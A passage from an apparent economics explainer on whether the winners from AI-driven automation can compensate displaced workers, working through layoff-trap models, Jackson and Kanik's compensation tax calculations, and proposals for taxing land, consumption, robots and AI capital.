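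Suppose there are ten firms, and AI can do for $20 what a worker does for $50. Displaced workers find other work that pays only $10, and all workers spend everything they earn, split equally among the ten firms. Replacing one worker saves a firm $30 and reduces total spending by $40. The firm loses only a tenth of that spending, or $4, so it gains $26, while the other nine lose $36 in total. If each firm replaces one worker, each loses $40 in sales to save $30 and ends up $10 worse off. A firm that replaced no one while the other nine did would be worse off by $36, because it would lose sales from their layoffs without saving anything.

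In general, a firm gains from replacing a worker if it saves more than the lost spending divided by the number of firms, but firms as a group gain only if the saving is greater than all the lost spending.

The outcome is less extreme if each additional task is harder to automate than the last. One of the paper's illustrations has seven firms, and AI costs 30% of the wage. Workers spend half their income at these firms, and displaced workers recover 30% of what they lose. The model's formulas then imply that firms automate 65% of tasks, although automating 35% would maximize their combined profit.

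If workers and owners both lose, moving money between them cannot fully compensate both. The paper therefore favours a tax on each automated task, which would be $36 in the ten-firm example. A tax on profits would not change firms' decisions, because any decision that raises profit before the tax also raises it after.

The result depends on displaced workers earning less than before. If they moved to better-paid jobs, their spending would rise, and firms would automate too little. The result also depends on little of the saved money returning to the same firms. In the ten-firm example, owners would have to spend 133% of the savings at these firms to replace the lost sales.

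The paper's totals also leave out buyers' gain from lower prices, as the paper partly acknowledges. AI does the same work as the people it replaces, so firms make as many goods as before, and their revenue falls because prices fall. For each worker replaced, firms lose $10 and the worker loses $40, but buyers pay $40 less for the same goods. The country's net loss is $10, not $50. This equals the $20 spent on AI minus the $10 the worker now earns elsewhere, assuming that the $20 goes abroad or pays for resources with other uses. As in the example of foreign AI, the country loses because the AI costs more than the worker's new job adds.

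Flexible wages would help here too. A worker whose alternative pays $10 would be better off keeping the old job for $19, and at that wage the firm would have no reason to buy AI. The paper finds that falling wages reduce excessive automation but do not eliminate it as long as AI remains cheaper than workers.

### What critics answer

*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht, criticises a similar scenario from the firm Citrini Research, in which layoffs reduce spending and lead to more layoffs. Albrecht replies that all output is someone's income. Money that no longer goes to workers goes to owners, who spend it or save it, and the savings pay for investment such as data centres. AI also makes services cheaper, so people buy more of them or have more left to spend on other things.

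This accounting is a good answer to the idea that the income from AI vanishes, but it does not guarantee that investment will rise as quickly as workers cut their spending. The same accounting holds in a recession, when output and income fall together.

Albrecht also argues from comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain by specialising in the work for which they give up the least other work. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at care. To provide as much care as a person does in an hour, AI would give up ten hours' worth of human coding, while the person would give up only one, so people should do the caring.

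Comparative advantage gives people work to do, but not necessarily a good wage. If an hour of AI costs $1 and provides as much care as ten hours of human work, nobody has reason to pay a human carer more than 10 cents an hour. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall in some tasks and sees this as the adjustment that keeps people employed. The winners could in principle compensate workers for lower wages, but the argument does not cover workers who find no job.

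Unpopular Front criticises the paper from the left. It compares the firms' predicament to the one Marx described, in which competition forces businesses to act against their common interest, and argues that a tax is too mild for such a deep problem. It calls for society to coordinate investment instead of leaving decisions about automation to competing firms.

So far there is little evidence of layoffs on the scale the trap requires. One of the paper's examples is the financial technology company Block, which cut nearly half its staff in February 2026. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. Sahm (2026) disagreed in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible*, because Block is not typical of American businesses. In an interview with Fortune (2026), the management professor Peter Cappelli advised people to look past headlines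 that blame AI for layoffs and read what the companies say. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says the effects so far are more nuanced than talk of a jobs apocalypse suggests. It puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026 and thinks AI may be part of the reason.

### Why idle workers break the compensation claim

If wages do not fall and displaced workers stay unemployed, the country can lose so much output that the winners cannot compensate them. In the watch example, the importing country gained 1.6% of national income from the 10% fall in price, but only because the wage could fall from $50 to about $43, which kept everyone in work. If a minimum wage or a union agreement kept the wage at $50, some workers would lose their jobs, and the lost output could exceed the gain.

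Watchmakers cannot cover their costs at that wage and the new price, so they lay off 26 of their 75 workers. Wheat growers face the same wage and price as before, so they hire nobody. In time, owners move their machines from watches to wheat, which uses only one worker for every three machines. Once the country stops making watches, 33 people work with its 100 machines and 67 are unemployed. The table uses constant cost shares and allows for cheaper watches. Gains and losses are percentages of initial national income.

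| Case | People without work | Workers | Capital owners | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage falls and everyone works | 0 | −4.5 | +6.1 | +1.6 |
| Wage stays at $50, machines cannot move | 26 | −10.5 | −1.3 | −11.8 |
| Wage stays at $50, machines move to wheat | 67 | −32.2 | +3.3 | −29.0 |

In the last case, giving workers the capital owners' entire gain would replace only a tenth of what workers lost. The terms of trade have improved, so the 1941 condition holds, but Samuelson's argument fails at an earlier step. The country could still afford its old consumption if it made its old output, but its firms no longer make that output, and the workers they laid off produce nothing else.

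The last case is extreme because the wage never adjusts and every machine moves. Unemployment is more likely to be temporary, but one year of it in the second case would cancel out more than seven years of the 1.6% gain the country gets once everyone is working again.

The form of compensation matters because the country has the people and machines to produce more than it does under the wage rule. Suppose employers could hire all 100 workers at about $43 a day, and capital owners paid each worker about $4 more. Workers would then have $47, which buys as much as $50 did before watches became cheaper, and capital owners would still be better off than at the start. If the wage rule kept 67 people unemployed, capital owners could not afford to compensate them in full, because the goods those people would have made would not be produced.

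## Calculating the transfer that leaves displaced workers no worse off

When AI leaves everyone in work and the country better off, the winners can compensate the losers, but this may take anywhere from a small part of their gain to nearly all of it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) presents a model simple enough to show exactly how large the payment must be and how it changes as AI improves. In the model's simplest version, a tax of at most 25% on the people who gain is enough to restore the losers' old wage. That figure assumes AI firms compete and the government knows who gained and who lost.

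### What sets the wages of the people AI replaces

Jackson and Kanik group workers by their relation to AI rather than by skill.

- Replaced workers do tasks that AI can also do, such as customer service, translation and routine coding.
- Builders, such as machine learning engineers and system architects, can make AI or work in the rest of the economy.
- Users, such as doctors and teachers, work with AI but neither compete with it nor build it.

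Nobody is unemployed in this model. AI harms replaced workers by lowering their wage. There are two production functions, both with constant returns:

AI = A × (replaced workers making AI)^a × (builders making AI)^(1−a)

final output = (other replaced workers + AI)^s × (other builders)^b × (users)^(1−s−b)

Here A is the productivity of AI, and the exponents are each input's share of costs. The plus sign in the second line means that a unit of AI does the same work as one replaced worker, so the two must cost the same as long as firms use both. If AI were cheaper, firms would buy only AI until the wage fell to match, and if it were more expensive, nobody would buy it. So the price of AI sets the replaced workers' wage, even if the AI industry employs very few people.

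In the simplest case there are no users, the other two groups are the same size, only builders make AI, and each group starts with half of income. We can count each group as one unit of labour. A is then the number of replaced workers whose work one builder can supply in the form of AI. Before AI, output is 1 and each group earns 0.5. Firms start using AI when A passes 1, and from then on two conditions determine wages:

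- Competition makes the price of AI equal to its cost, which is a builder's wage divided by A. Builders therefore earn A times as much as replaced workers.
- Firms that make the final good earn no profit. With equal cost shares, this keeps the product of the two wages at 0.25.

Together these give a wage of 0.5/√A for replaced workers and 0.5√A for builders. At A = 4, replaced workers earn 0.25, a loss of 0.25, and builders earn 1.00, a gain of 0.50. Three eighths of the builders make AI, which adds the equivalent of 1.5 workers for every replaced worker. Output rises from 1 to 1.25.

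### The tax that restores the old wage

Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same amount whatever the tax, so a tax on wages has the same effect as a lump-sum transfer. To bring replaced workers back to 0.5, the government has to collect 0.5 − 0.5/√A from builders who earn 0.5√A. This requires:

tax rate on builders = (√A − 1)/A

| A | Output | Replaced workers' wage | Builders' wage | Tax on builders | Share of builders' gain it takes |
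|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.001 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 4.4% | 95% |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 20.7% | 71% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 25% | 50% |
| 25 | 2.60 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 16% | 20% |
| 100 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 9% | 10% |

The tax rate rises until A = 4 because replaced workers' losses grow faster than builders' incomes. It then falls because replaced workers cannot lose more than the 0.5 they started with, while builders' incomes keep growing.

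In contrast, the share of the builders' gain that compensation takes falls from the beginning as A rises. At A = 1.1 the tax rate is low, but builders have gained little and have to hand over nearly all of it. About $20 moves between the groups for each $1 of net gain, so there is as little room for waste as when a small tariff is removed.

The tax peaks at 25% when each group starts with half of income, but the same formulas imply that the peak never exceeds about 37%, however income is divided. If replaced workers start with 90% of income, for example, the tax peaks at 35%. Builders then have little income to tax, but the replaced workers' wage has fallen by only 10% at that point.

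Adding users to the calculation adds a second group that gains. If the three groups are the same size and each starts with a third of income, output and users' wages both rise by 16% at A = 4. Restoring the replaced workers' wage takes 63% of the builders' gain if builders pay alone, or 53% of both groups' gains if users contribute at the same rate. Jackson and Kanik leave users out of their tax calculations because users need no help, but users could still contribute.

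How long the payments have to last depends on who makes AI. In the simplest case they never end, because the replaced workers' wage keeps falling towards zero. If replaced workers instead account for half the cost of making AI, for example by checking its output, firms adopt AI at A = 2. The replaced workers' wage then falls to 0.29 when A reaches about 3.5, by which point they all work in the AI industry. Their wage then rises with output and is back to 0.5 at A = 10.4. But if AI can also do their part of making AI, a possibility that Jackson and Kanik examine separately, the wage never recovers and is about 0.10 at A = 10.4.

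### Restoring the old wage or sharing the gain

The smallest transfer that leaves nobody worse off restores the old wage. At A = 4, taxing builders at any rate from 25% to 50% leaves both groups at least as well off as before AI. At A = 1.1 the range is only 4.4% to 4.7%, and at A = 100 it is 9% to 90%. The compensation corollary implies that such a range exists, but it gives no reason to choose one rate over another.

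Jackson and Kanik also consider giving replaced workers the same share of output as before AI, which is half in the simplest case. The required tax is ½ × (1 − 1/A), which keeps rising toward 50% as A grows. It is 37.5% at A = 4, where each group ends up with 0.625, and 49.5% at A = 100.

The two targets therefore require opposite changes in policy as AI improves. Near the start they need almost the same tax, so a government could put off choosing between them. By A = 100, restoring the old wage leaves replaced workers with 0.5 and builders with 4.55, while equal sharing gives each group about 2.5.

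Sharing the gain needs a different argument from compensating a loss, and Korinek and Stiglitz's point about missing insurance can be the basis for one. If transfers cost nothing, people who dislike risk would have agreed to split the total equally before they knew who would gain or lose.

Even the smaller target is uncertain, because wages might have grown without AI. If they would have grown by 2% a year, a worker who gets back the old wage after ten years is still 18% below what he or she would have earned without AI. This question doesn't arise in the model, because nothing in it changes except AI.

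### When one firm makes all the AI

A single AI supplier makes less AI than competing firms would and charges more for it. The next table shows the results of Jackson and Kanik's equations for this case at A = 4.

| | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Replaced workers' wage | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Builders' wage | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| AI firm's profit | 0 | 0.12 |
| Payment that restores the old wage | 0.25 | 0.15 |

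A monopoly in AI reduces the wage loss of replaced workers because it keeps the price of AI, which sets their wage, higher than it would be under competition. It also reduces output, and part of the remaining output goes to the AI firm as profit.

In this example, taxing away all of that profit would cover about 5% of the replaced workers' loss at A = 1.1 and 77% at A = 4. Profit first matches the loss at about A = 5.9. By A = 100, profit is more than three times the loss, and a 28% tax on it would be enough to compensate them.

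Profit is small at first because it equals the amount of AI sold times the profit on each unit, and both are small just after adoption begins. The fall in the wage is also small, but it applies to every replaced worker. If A exceeds 1 by a small amount g, profit is roughly g²/16 and the workers' loss is roughly g/8, so doubling g quadruples the profit but only doubles the loss. Economists call the loss first-order and the profit second-order.

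Most of the early gain goes to builders, whose wages AI has raised. Jackson and Kanik prove that a tax on builders alone can always pay for the compensation, even under monopoly, because the firm's mark-up grows more slowly than AI's productivity, so total wages rise. At A = 4, the tax rate on builders would be 21%, or 6.5% if profit were also taxed at 90%.

### Capping the price or taxing away the profit

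At A = 4, the monopolist charges 0.35 for a unit of AI that costs it 0.18 to make. Suppose the government caps the price at 0.25, the competitive level. The firm can then no longer raise the price by making less AI. If it also has to supply everything buyers want at 0.25, it must make the competitive amount. It has to hire more builders, which raises their wage to 1.00 and the cost of a unit of AI to 0.25. Profit disappears and output rises to 1.25.

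The duty to supply is essential because Jackson and Kanik's monopolist takes into account that its own hiring raises builders' wages. Under a cap alone, it could still profit by hiring fewer builders, paying them less and leaving some buyers without AI.

Jackson and Kanik also treat a 100% tax on profit as a way to restore competition. They assume that a firm that keeps no profit, whatever it does, will make the competitive amount of AI, but it might as easily make less or stop. A tax below 100%, even one of 99%, would not change how much the firm makes.

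If the government restores the replaced workers' old wage in every case, builders do best under competition. They keep 0.75 after tax, compared with 0.63 under monopoly when the government takes half of the monopolist's profit and 0.57 when it takes none.

A price cap without compensation lowers the replaced workers' wage from 0.35 to 0.25. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) find a similar conflict between lowering the price of AI and protecting workers when they ask how an AI firm that cares about society should set its price. Such a firm should charge closer to the cost of supplying AI if it cares about overall welfare as well as profit, but if it wants to keep the labour market stable, it should at first charge even more than a profit-maximising firm, especially when its AI might displace people on low incomes.

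The model also leaves out the cost of training an AI system, which a workable cap would have to let the developer recover. Jackson and Kanik leave open whether the prospect of monopoly profit speeds up AI development enough to justify the lost output.

### If machines make the AI

In this model, labour is the only input needed to make AI, so the gains under competition go to wages. In reality, AI also needs chips, data centres and electricity. Jackson and Kanik note that when such inputs are scarce, their owners receive part of the gain, and the tax should fall on those owners too.

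When the inputs to AI are not scarce, the winners are again outside the AI industry. Suppose machines make the AI, anyone can build more of them, and a unit of AI costs 0.25 to supply. The price of AI is the same as in the competitive case at A = 4, so wages are too. Replaced workers earn 0.25, and the people who used to build AI earn 1.00 in the rest of the economy, where cheap AI makes their work more valuable. The owners of the machines only cover their costs.

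In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) separate rent from the normal return to capital, which investors need in order to invest at all. The distinction matters for taxes because taxing the normal return discourages investment, while taxing rent does not. But the two are hard to tell apart, because a high profit may be the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed. Investors who expected to lose that reward might not have taken the risk.

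Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which capital receives nearly all income, so taxes on wages could raise only a tiny share of output. In Jackson and Kanik's simplest case, builders' wages instead come to make up almost all of output, which is why such a low tax is enough at A = 100.

### If the AI comes from abroad

In the calculation, all the winners and losers live in one country. Suppose instead that the replaced workers live in a separate country and sell their work to the builders' country. At A = 4, the two countries' combined output has risen by 25%, but the replaced workers' country has lost half its income. It has no winners to tax, so, like the watch exporter, it would need money from abroad.

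A country with both builders and replaced workers is in a better position, even if the AI monopolist is foreign. At A = 4, the monopolist takes its profit of 0.12 abroad, but total wages at home still rise from 1 to 1.07 if the monopolist hires its builders in that country. The country can then compensate its replaced workers, but the builders have to pay the whole amount.

A country may be unable to tax even its own AI firms. Athey and Scott Morton warn that concentrated ownership, even by domestic firms, could give AI owners enough political power to avoid paying taxes.

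### If the government cannot tell who has lost

Jackson and Kanik's government can tax builders and pay replaced workers because it knows who belongs to each group. Suppose it does not know, and has to tax all wages at one rate and pay everyone the same amount. At A = 4, it needs a 67% tax to bring replaced workers back to 0.5. Most of the extra revenue goes back to the people who paid it, and builders end up with 0.75, the same as with the 25% tax.

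The higher rate would do no harm if people worked the same amount regardless of the tax. But they may work less when they keep only a third of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood show that the tax rate that raises the most money is lower when people respond more strongly to taxes.

A government cannot identify who has lost to AI from wages alone, since a person may have been poorly paid all along. Job titles may not be enough either. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) describe how AI speeds up some tasks, simplifies others and fully automates others, which changes what each worker is best at. If AI lets less skilled people do work that used to need an expert, the expert counts as displaced and the less skilled person as a winner. Standard tax theory also assumes that a government cannot observe how much a person is able to earn, although Korinek and Lockwood think governments could learn quite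 a bit about it.

Replaced workers can also retrain as builders. In the simplest case, this does not narrow the wage gap, because the extra builders make more AI instead of driving down one another's wages. But it helps those who retrain and makes compensating the rest cheaper. If a tenth of replaced workers became builders at A = 4, the tax needed to restore the old wage for the rest would fall from 25% to about 20%.

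However, compensation makes retraining less attractive. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) raises the same concern about generous income replacement. Without a transfer, a replaced worker who becomes a builder at A = 4 goes from 0.25 to 1.00. With full compensation, the same worker goes from 0.50 to 0.75, so the gain from retraining is a third as large.

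## Raising the money with taxes that change behaviour

Jackson and Kanik's 25% tax on AI builders restores the replaced workers' old wage only if builders do not work less in response. If they do work less, the damage depends heavily on whether the government can tell the winners from the losers.

Suppose people work 0.3% less for each 1% fall in what they keep from an hour's pay. Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2022) treat a response close to this as realistic in *Generalized Compensation Principle*. With this response, if one builder can supply AI that does the work of four replaced workers (A = 4), the tax on builders has to be 27.5% instead of 25% to collect the same amount. Builders lose about $1.05 for every dollar the government collects, so only a small part of the gain is lost.

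The earlier figure of 67% no longer holds if the government cannot tell the groups apart and has to tax everyone at one rate. With the same response to taxes as before, people cut their hours so much that no rate brings replaced workers' income above about 0.36, compared with the 0.5 they started with.

### Why governments cannot fit a transfer to each loss

A lump-sum transfer matched to each person's loss would avoid the problem, but the government would have to know what each person would have earned without AI. A translator who earns $40,000 may have lost $20,000 to AI or may have decided to work part-time. If the government pays people for the drop in their earnings, they can qualify by working less, so the payment is no longer lump-sum.

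Basing the payments on old tax records would remove that temptation, since nobody can change what they earned in 2022. But although the records show who was a translator then, they don't show who has lost income since. And if people expect another round of payments, they may choose or keep a job to qualify.

In *Lumpsum Compensation*, Kemp and Wan call it a cliché that lump-sum schemes have little practical significance because the information they need costs too much or they give people the wrong incentives. They hoped their own result would soften this verdict. Another approach is to look for ordinary taxes that could compensate everyone without lump-sum transfers.

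### Taxes that hold households at their old prices

In *The Gains From Free Trade*, a working paper that they developed into a 1986 article, Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman show that a government can use taxes and subsidies on goods and factors of production to compensate everyone who loses from trade. The government does not need to know who has lost, because everyone faces the same rates.

The government lets firms buy and sell at the new prices but uses taxes and subsidies to keep the prices households face, including their after-tax wages and returns to capital, at the old levels. Because these prices haven't changed, households buy the same goods, do the same amount of work and are exactly as well off as before.

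In the watch example, the country starts without trade, makes 50 watches and 50 units of wheat a day, and sells each for $100. It then opens to trade, and watches cost $90 on the world market. With constant cost shares, firms would now pay workers about $42.70 a day and machine owners about $52.70.

| | Households pay or receive | Firms pay or receive | Government revenue per day |
|---|---|---|---|
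| 50 watches | $100 | $90 | +$500 |
| 50 units of wheat | $100 | $100 | 0 |
| 100 workers | $50 | $42.70 | −$730 |
| 100 machines | $50 | $52.70 | +$270 |
| Total | | | +$40 |

The government taxes watches and the income from machines, and tops up wages. It has $40 a day left over, the same 0.4% of national income that remained after compensation in the earlier lump-sum calculation.

Revenue cannot be negative under the assumptions of the example. The argument has four steps:

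1. Firms make no profit, so what they pay for labour and capital adds up to the value of their output at world prices.
2. Households go on buying the goods they bought before.
3. Households spend everything they receive, so the government is left with the value of the new output minus what the old goods cost, both at world prices.
4. As in Samuelson's proof, the new output is worth at least as much as the old goods, because firms could still have made those.

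If revenue is positive, the government can make everyone better off by cutting the tax on something everyone buys. In the example, it could let the price of a watch fall from $100 to about $99.

For a country that already trades, the old goods include imports, so the fourth step needs Dixit and Norman's condition that the country was not using its trade restrictions to get better prices from foreigners.

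### What the scheme requires

The government must be able to set a separate rate for every good and every factor whose price has changed. In the earlier example where AI lowered the office wage and raised the manual wage, the government would have to subsidise office work and tax manual work. Employers and workers would then have a reason to describe manual jobs as office jobs. If AI affects hundreds of occupations differently, each needs its own rate, and the scheme still treats everyone within an occupation alike.

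It must also tax away any increase in pure profit, which is what firms have left after paying for all their inputs, including the normal return to capital. Otherwise the firms' owners can buy more than before, which leaves less for the government. In the watch example, letting owners keep an extra $50 a day in profit would turn the $40 surplus into a deficit.

*Limits to the Potential Gains from Economic Integration* (Hammond and Sempere, 1995) includes this requirement in its version of the scheme, which freezes dividends along with prices and wages. The scheme pays every person an equal share of the surplus.

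The profit requirement is a serious constraint for AI firms with market power. A new AI company has paid no dividends, so freezing dividends at their current level means that its owners never receive any pure profit. They would have little reason to take the risk of developing a better model. If the owners are foreign, the government may be unable to tax them at all.

### From trade to technology

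Like the argument for lump-sum compensation, the argument that revenue cannot be negative also applies to an invention, because firms can still make the old goods. Hammond and Sempere apply the scheme generally to policies that make a country's production more efficient, including opening to trade.

In the earlier case, AI makes wheat growers 10% more productive and world prices stay the same. Firms would then pay workers about $47.70 and machine owners about $57.70. To keep both at $50, the government pays $230 a day in wage subsidies and collects $770 a day from machine owners. Its surplus is $540 a day, compared with $40 in the trade example, so it has far more room for mistakes.

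The proof is harder to apply to new products. Korinek and Stiglitz note that a new product can be treated as one whose price has fallen from infinity. Keeping households at their old prices would then mean taxing an AI tutor so heavily that nobody bought one. A sensible government would let people buy one, but they might then buy less of the goods that bring in revenue, and the proof would no longer apply.

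*Policy Implications of the Trade and Wages Debate* (Deardorff, 1999) argues that the choice of policy should not depend on whether trade or technology lowered wages. In its model, workers decide whether to acquire skills, and the government wants to raise the incomes of those who do not. Lump-sum transfers would distort nothing, but Deardorff considers them almost impossible in practice. A tax on skilled work that funds a subsidy to unskilled work distorts only the decision to train. Taxing one industry's output and subsidising another's also distorts what firms make, and a tariff distorts what people buy as well.

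Deardorff therefore prefers taxes and subsidies on labour itself, whatever caused the inequality. On this reasoning, a wage subsidy is a better response to AI than a tax on the industries that use it, and a tariff on foreign AI is worse than either.

### When the taxes leave nothing to share

The proof shows that revenue cannot be negative, but it can be zero. Kemp and Wan objected in 1986 that the tax scheme may bring no gain in cases where lump-sum transfers would bring one.

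One reason is that households still pay the old prices, so they do not switch to the goods that have become cheaper. In the watch example, lump-sum transfers would let them buy more watches and less wheat, and the country would have about $53 a day to share, compared with $40 under the tax scheme. If no workers or machines could move from watches to wheat, lump-sum transfers would still leave about $13 a day to share. The tax scheme would leave nothing, because its whole $40 comes from changes in production.

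Feenstra and Lewis (1991), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance and Pareto Gains From Trade*, show why production might not change. If the scheme leaves a watchmaker with $50 a day after tax in either industry, they have no incentive to move to wheat, which might mean retraining or selling a house.

One proposal is to offer the same subsidy to everyone willing to change industries. At the new world prices, an extra worker adds $50 a day in wheat but $45 in watches, so the first worker to move from watches to wheat adds $5 a day. If the government offers $2 a day, people whose moving costs are below $2 will accept, and the government keeps the rest of what they add. It needs to know how moving costs vary across the population, but not what any individual's cost is.

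The subsidy overpays people who would have moved for less. If nearly everyone's moving costs exceed what a move adds to output, the country has no gain to collect.

Income taxes have a similar drawback. *Redistributing the Gains From Trade Through Progressive Taxation* finds that a more progressive income tax partly insures workers who lose income to imports, but also gives them less reason to leave places that have lost their comparative advantage.

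### When the government sees only incomes

Many governments rely heavily on income taxes, which treat everyone with the same income alike. In *Is it possible to redistribute the gains from trade using income taxation?*, Spector (2001) finds that opening to trade can make it harder for such a government to redistribute. Even after the government makes the best adjustments it can to its taxes, social welfare may be lower than without trade.

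In a country that doesn't trade, taxes can influence wages even before they redistribute any money. If they encourage skilled people to work more, unskilled labour becomes relatively scarce and its wage rises. In a small trading country like the one in the watch example, world prices determine wages, so the government can't use taxes to change them in this way.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, the price of AI sets the wage of the workers it replaces. If a country imports AI at a fixed price, making these workers scarcer will not raise their wage, because firms can buy more AI instead. AI could therefore make this way of raising wages ineffective even in a country that trades little else.

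Dixit and Norman's result still holds, because the government in their model can tax each good and each kind of labour separately. The government in Spector's model has less information and fewer taxes. Spector also judges the outcome by a measure of social welfare that favours equality. He shows only that welfare may fall.

### Compensating Americans for industrial robots

Schulz and colleagues calculated how an income tax would have had to change to compensate people for an earlier wave of automation. They derived a formula for adjusting an existing income tax after a small shock to wages so that everyone is as well off as before. The version published in 2023 describes the method and applies it to robots in the United States, but the figures here come from the 2022 working paper.

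The first step is to cut each person's tax bill by the after-tax income they have lost. If a worker earning $60,000 takes a 1% wage cut, they lose $600 before tax. They would have paid $139 of that in tax, so a tax cut of $461 makes up the loss.

These tax cuts also change the marginal tax rate, which is the tax on an additional dollar of earnings. If the rate falls, people work more. This lowers the wage for their skill, so they need more compensation. It also changes the wages of workers with other skills. Schulz and colleagues compensate for these effects, then for the effects of that compensation, and so on until nothing more changes.

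Finally, they calculate how all this affects the government's budget, and call a shock compensable if the budget does not go into deficit. This is a version of the Kaldor–Hicks test for a government that has only an income tax.

Schulz and colleagues took their estimates of how robots affect wages from Acemoglu and Restrepo, who compared people with similar skills living in areas with different exposure to robots. The estimates are for one more robot per thousand workers, roughly the increase in the United States between 1990 and 2007.

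| Position in the wage distribution | Annual income | Effect of robots on the wage | Change in tax bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $9,500 | −0.76% | −$70 |
| 85th percentile | $75,500 | +0.06% | −$58 |

The tax cut at the 10th percentile equals 97% of the income lost. Workers at the 85th percentile gained about $44 from robots, and they also receive a tax cut, equal to 132% of that gain. If wages did not respond to the tax changes, these workers would pay $33 more in tax. But the reform also lowers marginal tax rates, which makes people work more and pushes wages down, so the workers who gained from robots need compensation for the lower wages.

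With the compensation, the government runs a deficit of $145. The model sets the population to one, so this is an average per person per year, or $14.5 billion for every 100 million people. About $47 of the $145 would arise without any compensation, because people who earn less pay less tax. The tax reform adds the other $98.

By the paper's own criterion, an income tax alone could not compensate Americans for robots. But robots did not necessarily make the country poorer. The model leaves out the gains of people who own robots or the companies that use them, because labour is its only input and firms make no profit. Comparing local areas also misses benefits that reached all of them, such as cheaper cars. The $145 is better read as the amount that sources other than the tax on wages would have to provide.

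The formula becomes less accurate as the shock grows. Schulz and colleagues tested this with a made-up shock that mainly hits middle-income workers.

| Size of the wage shock | Smallest share of the loss offset, all workers | Smallest share offset, workers still worse off |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.8% | — |
| 5% | 78% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 53.6% | 87.4% |

The middle column counts both overpayment and underpayment as errors. With a 10% shock, workers who are still worse off have recovered at least 87.4% of their loss, so the 53.6% must be for someone who was overpaid. Coverage falls because the formula is designed for small shocks, not because the government runs out of money, which these percentages don't measure. A government that recalculated the tax changes for a large shock might do better.

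Schulz and colleagues consider their formula suitable for the gradual introduction of robots, but less suitable for a large one-time shock. It also cannot help if AI hurts one worker but not another with the same income. The government could add different rates for different industries, but the formula allows this only if people do not change industries to get a better rate.

### Land, existing capital and other rents

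Since taxing wages may not raise enough money, economists have proposed other tax bases for an economy with AI. Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxing things in fixed supply, such as land. If land limits production as machines multiply, its owners will gain, and taxing those gains will not reduce the amount of land.

If the earlier one-good economy, where machines double the total workforce, used land instead of capital, a 26% tax on land income would make up for the workers' loss of 13.8% of initial output. Landowners would still keep about 30% of their gain.

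Korinek and Stiglitz extend the argument to capital that already exists. If AI suddenly makes a building more valuable, taxing the windfall does not affect the decision to build it, because it has already been built. But the government has to distinguish old capital from new, since a tax on new buildings would discourage construction. It also has to convince investors that it will not later tax their new buildings as old capital.

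They also show that a tax on all capital can pay for compensation, even though it discourages investment, as long as the supply of capital does not respond too strongly to the tax. Shortening patents is another possibility. Other firms could then use an invention sooner, which would lower prices for everyone, but inventors would have less incentive to invent.

Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum and unique datasets to the list of fixed factors. They caution that taxes on these factors can raise only limited revenue in today's economy, though such taxes would become more valuable as wages shrink as a share of income. A dataset is a less secure tax base than land because, if a company spent money to collect it, the income from it is partly a return on that investment.

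### Consumption before capital

Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes in an economy where AI has replaced most labour but people still do most of the consuming. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. People who already own AI shares pay the tax when they spend their wealth, but it does not discourage them from saving more.

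Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 5% a year. With a 25% tax on purchases, they can buy goods worth $80 today or $84 next year, so waiting still gets them 5% more. A 25% tax on capital income would cut that gain to 3.75%.

Korinek and Lockwood would apply the same reasoning to taxes on AI services. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, makes sense if households pay it on their own use. If an accounting firm also has to pay it, the firm will use too little AI, even where AI is the cheaper way to do the work. They therefore object to taxing robots or computing power at this stage.

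A consumption tax can raise a lot of money, but it does not target the winners. In the case at A = 4, a government that taxed all consumption at one rate and shared the revenue equally would need a rate of 200% of the pre-tax price to restore the replaced workers' income, even if nobody worked less because of the tax. The tax would also collect nothing from foreign owners of AI who spend their profits in their own countries.

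Korinek and Lockwood would tax capital later, if autonomous AI systems used most of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on such AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. A higher tax would give people more now but leave less capital to tax later.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, agrees that consumption taxes will probably become more important but worries less about taxing capital. Most countries already tax dividends, interest and corporate profits. He argues that these taxes help people see the economic system as legitimate, which may matter more than some lost investment, especially if AI makes its owners very rich.

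### Robot taxes

The main argument for taxing robots is that the tax can raise wages directly, which helps if the government cannot identify who has lost out. Naito (2003), in *Redistribution, Production Inefficiency and Decentralized Efficiency*, uses the Stolper–Samuelson theorem to make a similar case. When a government lacks information about individuals, it can be efficient to distort what firms produce in order to change wages.

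In the watch example, a 1% subsidy to watchmaking raises the wage by about 1.5% and lowers the return to capital by 0.5%. Workers benefit without having to prove a loss. The cost of the distortion is again the area of a triangle, so it is tiny for a small subsidy but quadruples when the subsidy doubles. The same arithmetic supports a small tax on robots, but not one large enough to undo a large fall in wages.

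Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) provides formulas for setting such a tax. The formulas use a few measurable quantities ("sufficient statistics"), such as a technology's effect on wages at different income levels, in place of a full model of the economy. Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may shrink as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

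Other models give different answers, according to the research review in Luduvice and Pinheiro's *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (2026). Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxing robots can be worthwhile as long as routine workers remain in the labour force. Thuemmel finds that the best policy could be either a tax or a subsidy when workers can change occupations.

### Taxing the income from AI capital

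In a study published through the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, economists Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate the effects of a US tax on income from AI capital. Their model includes low-skill workers, high-skill workers and entrepreneurs, and treats AI as a type of capital alongside buildings and equipment. In the model, the government taxes income from AI capital and pays everyone an equal share of the revenue.

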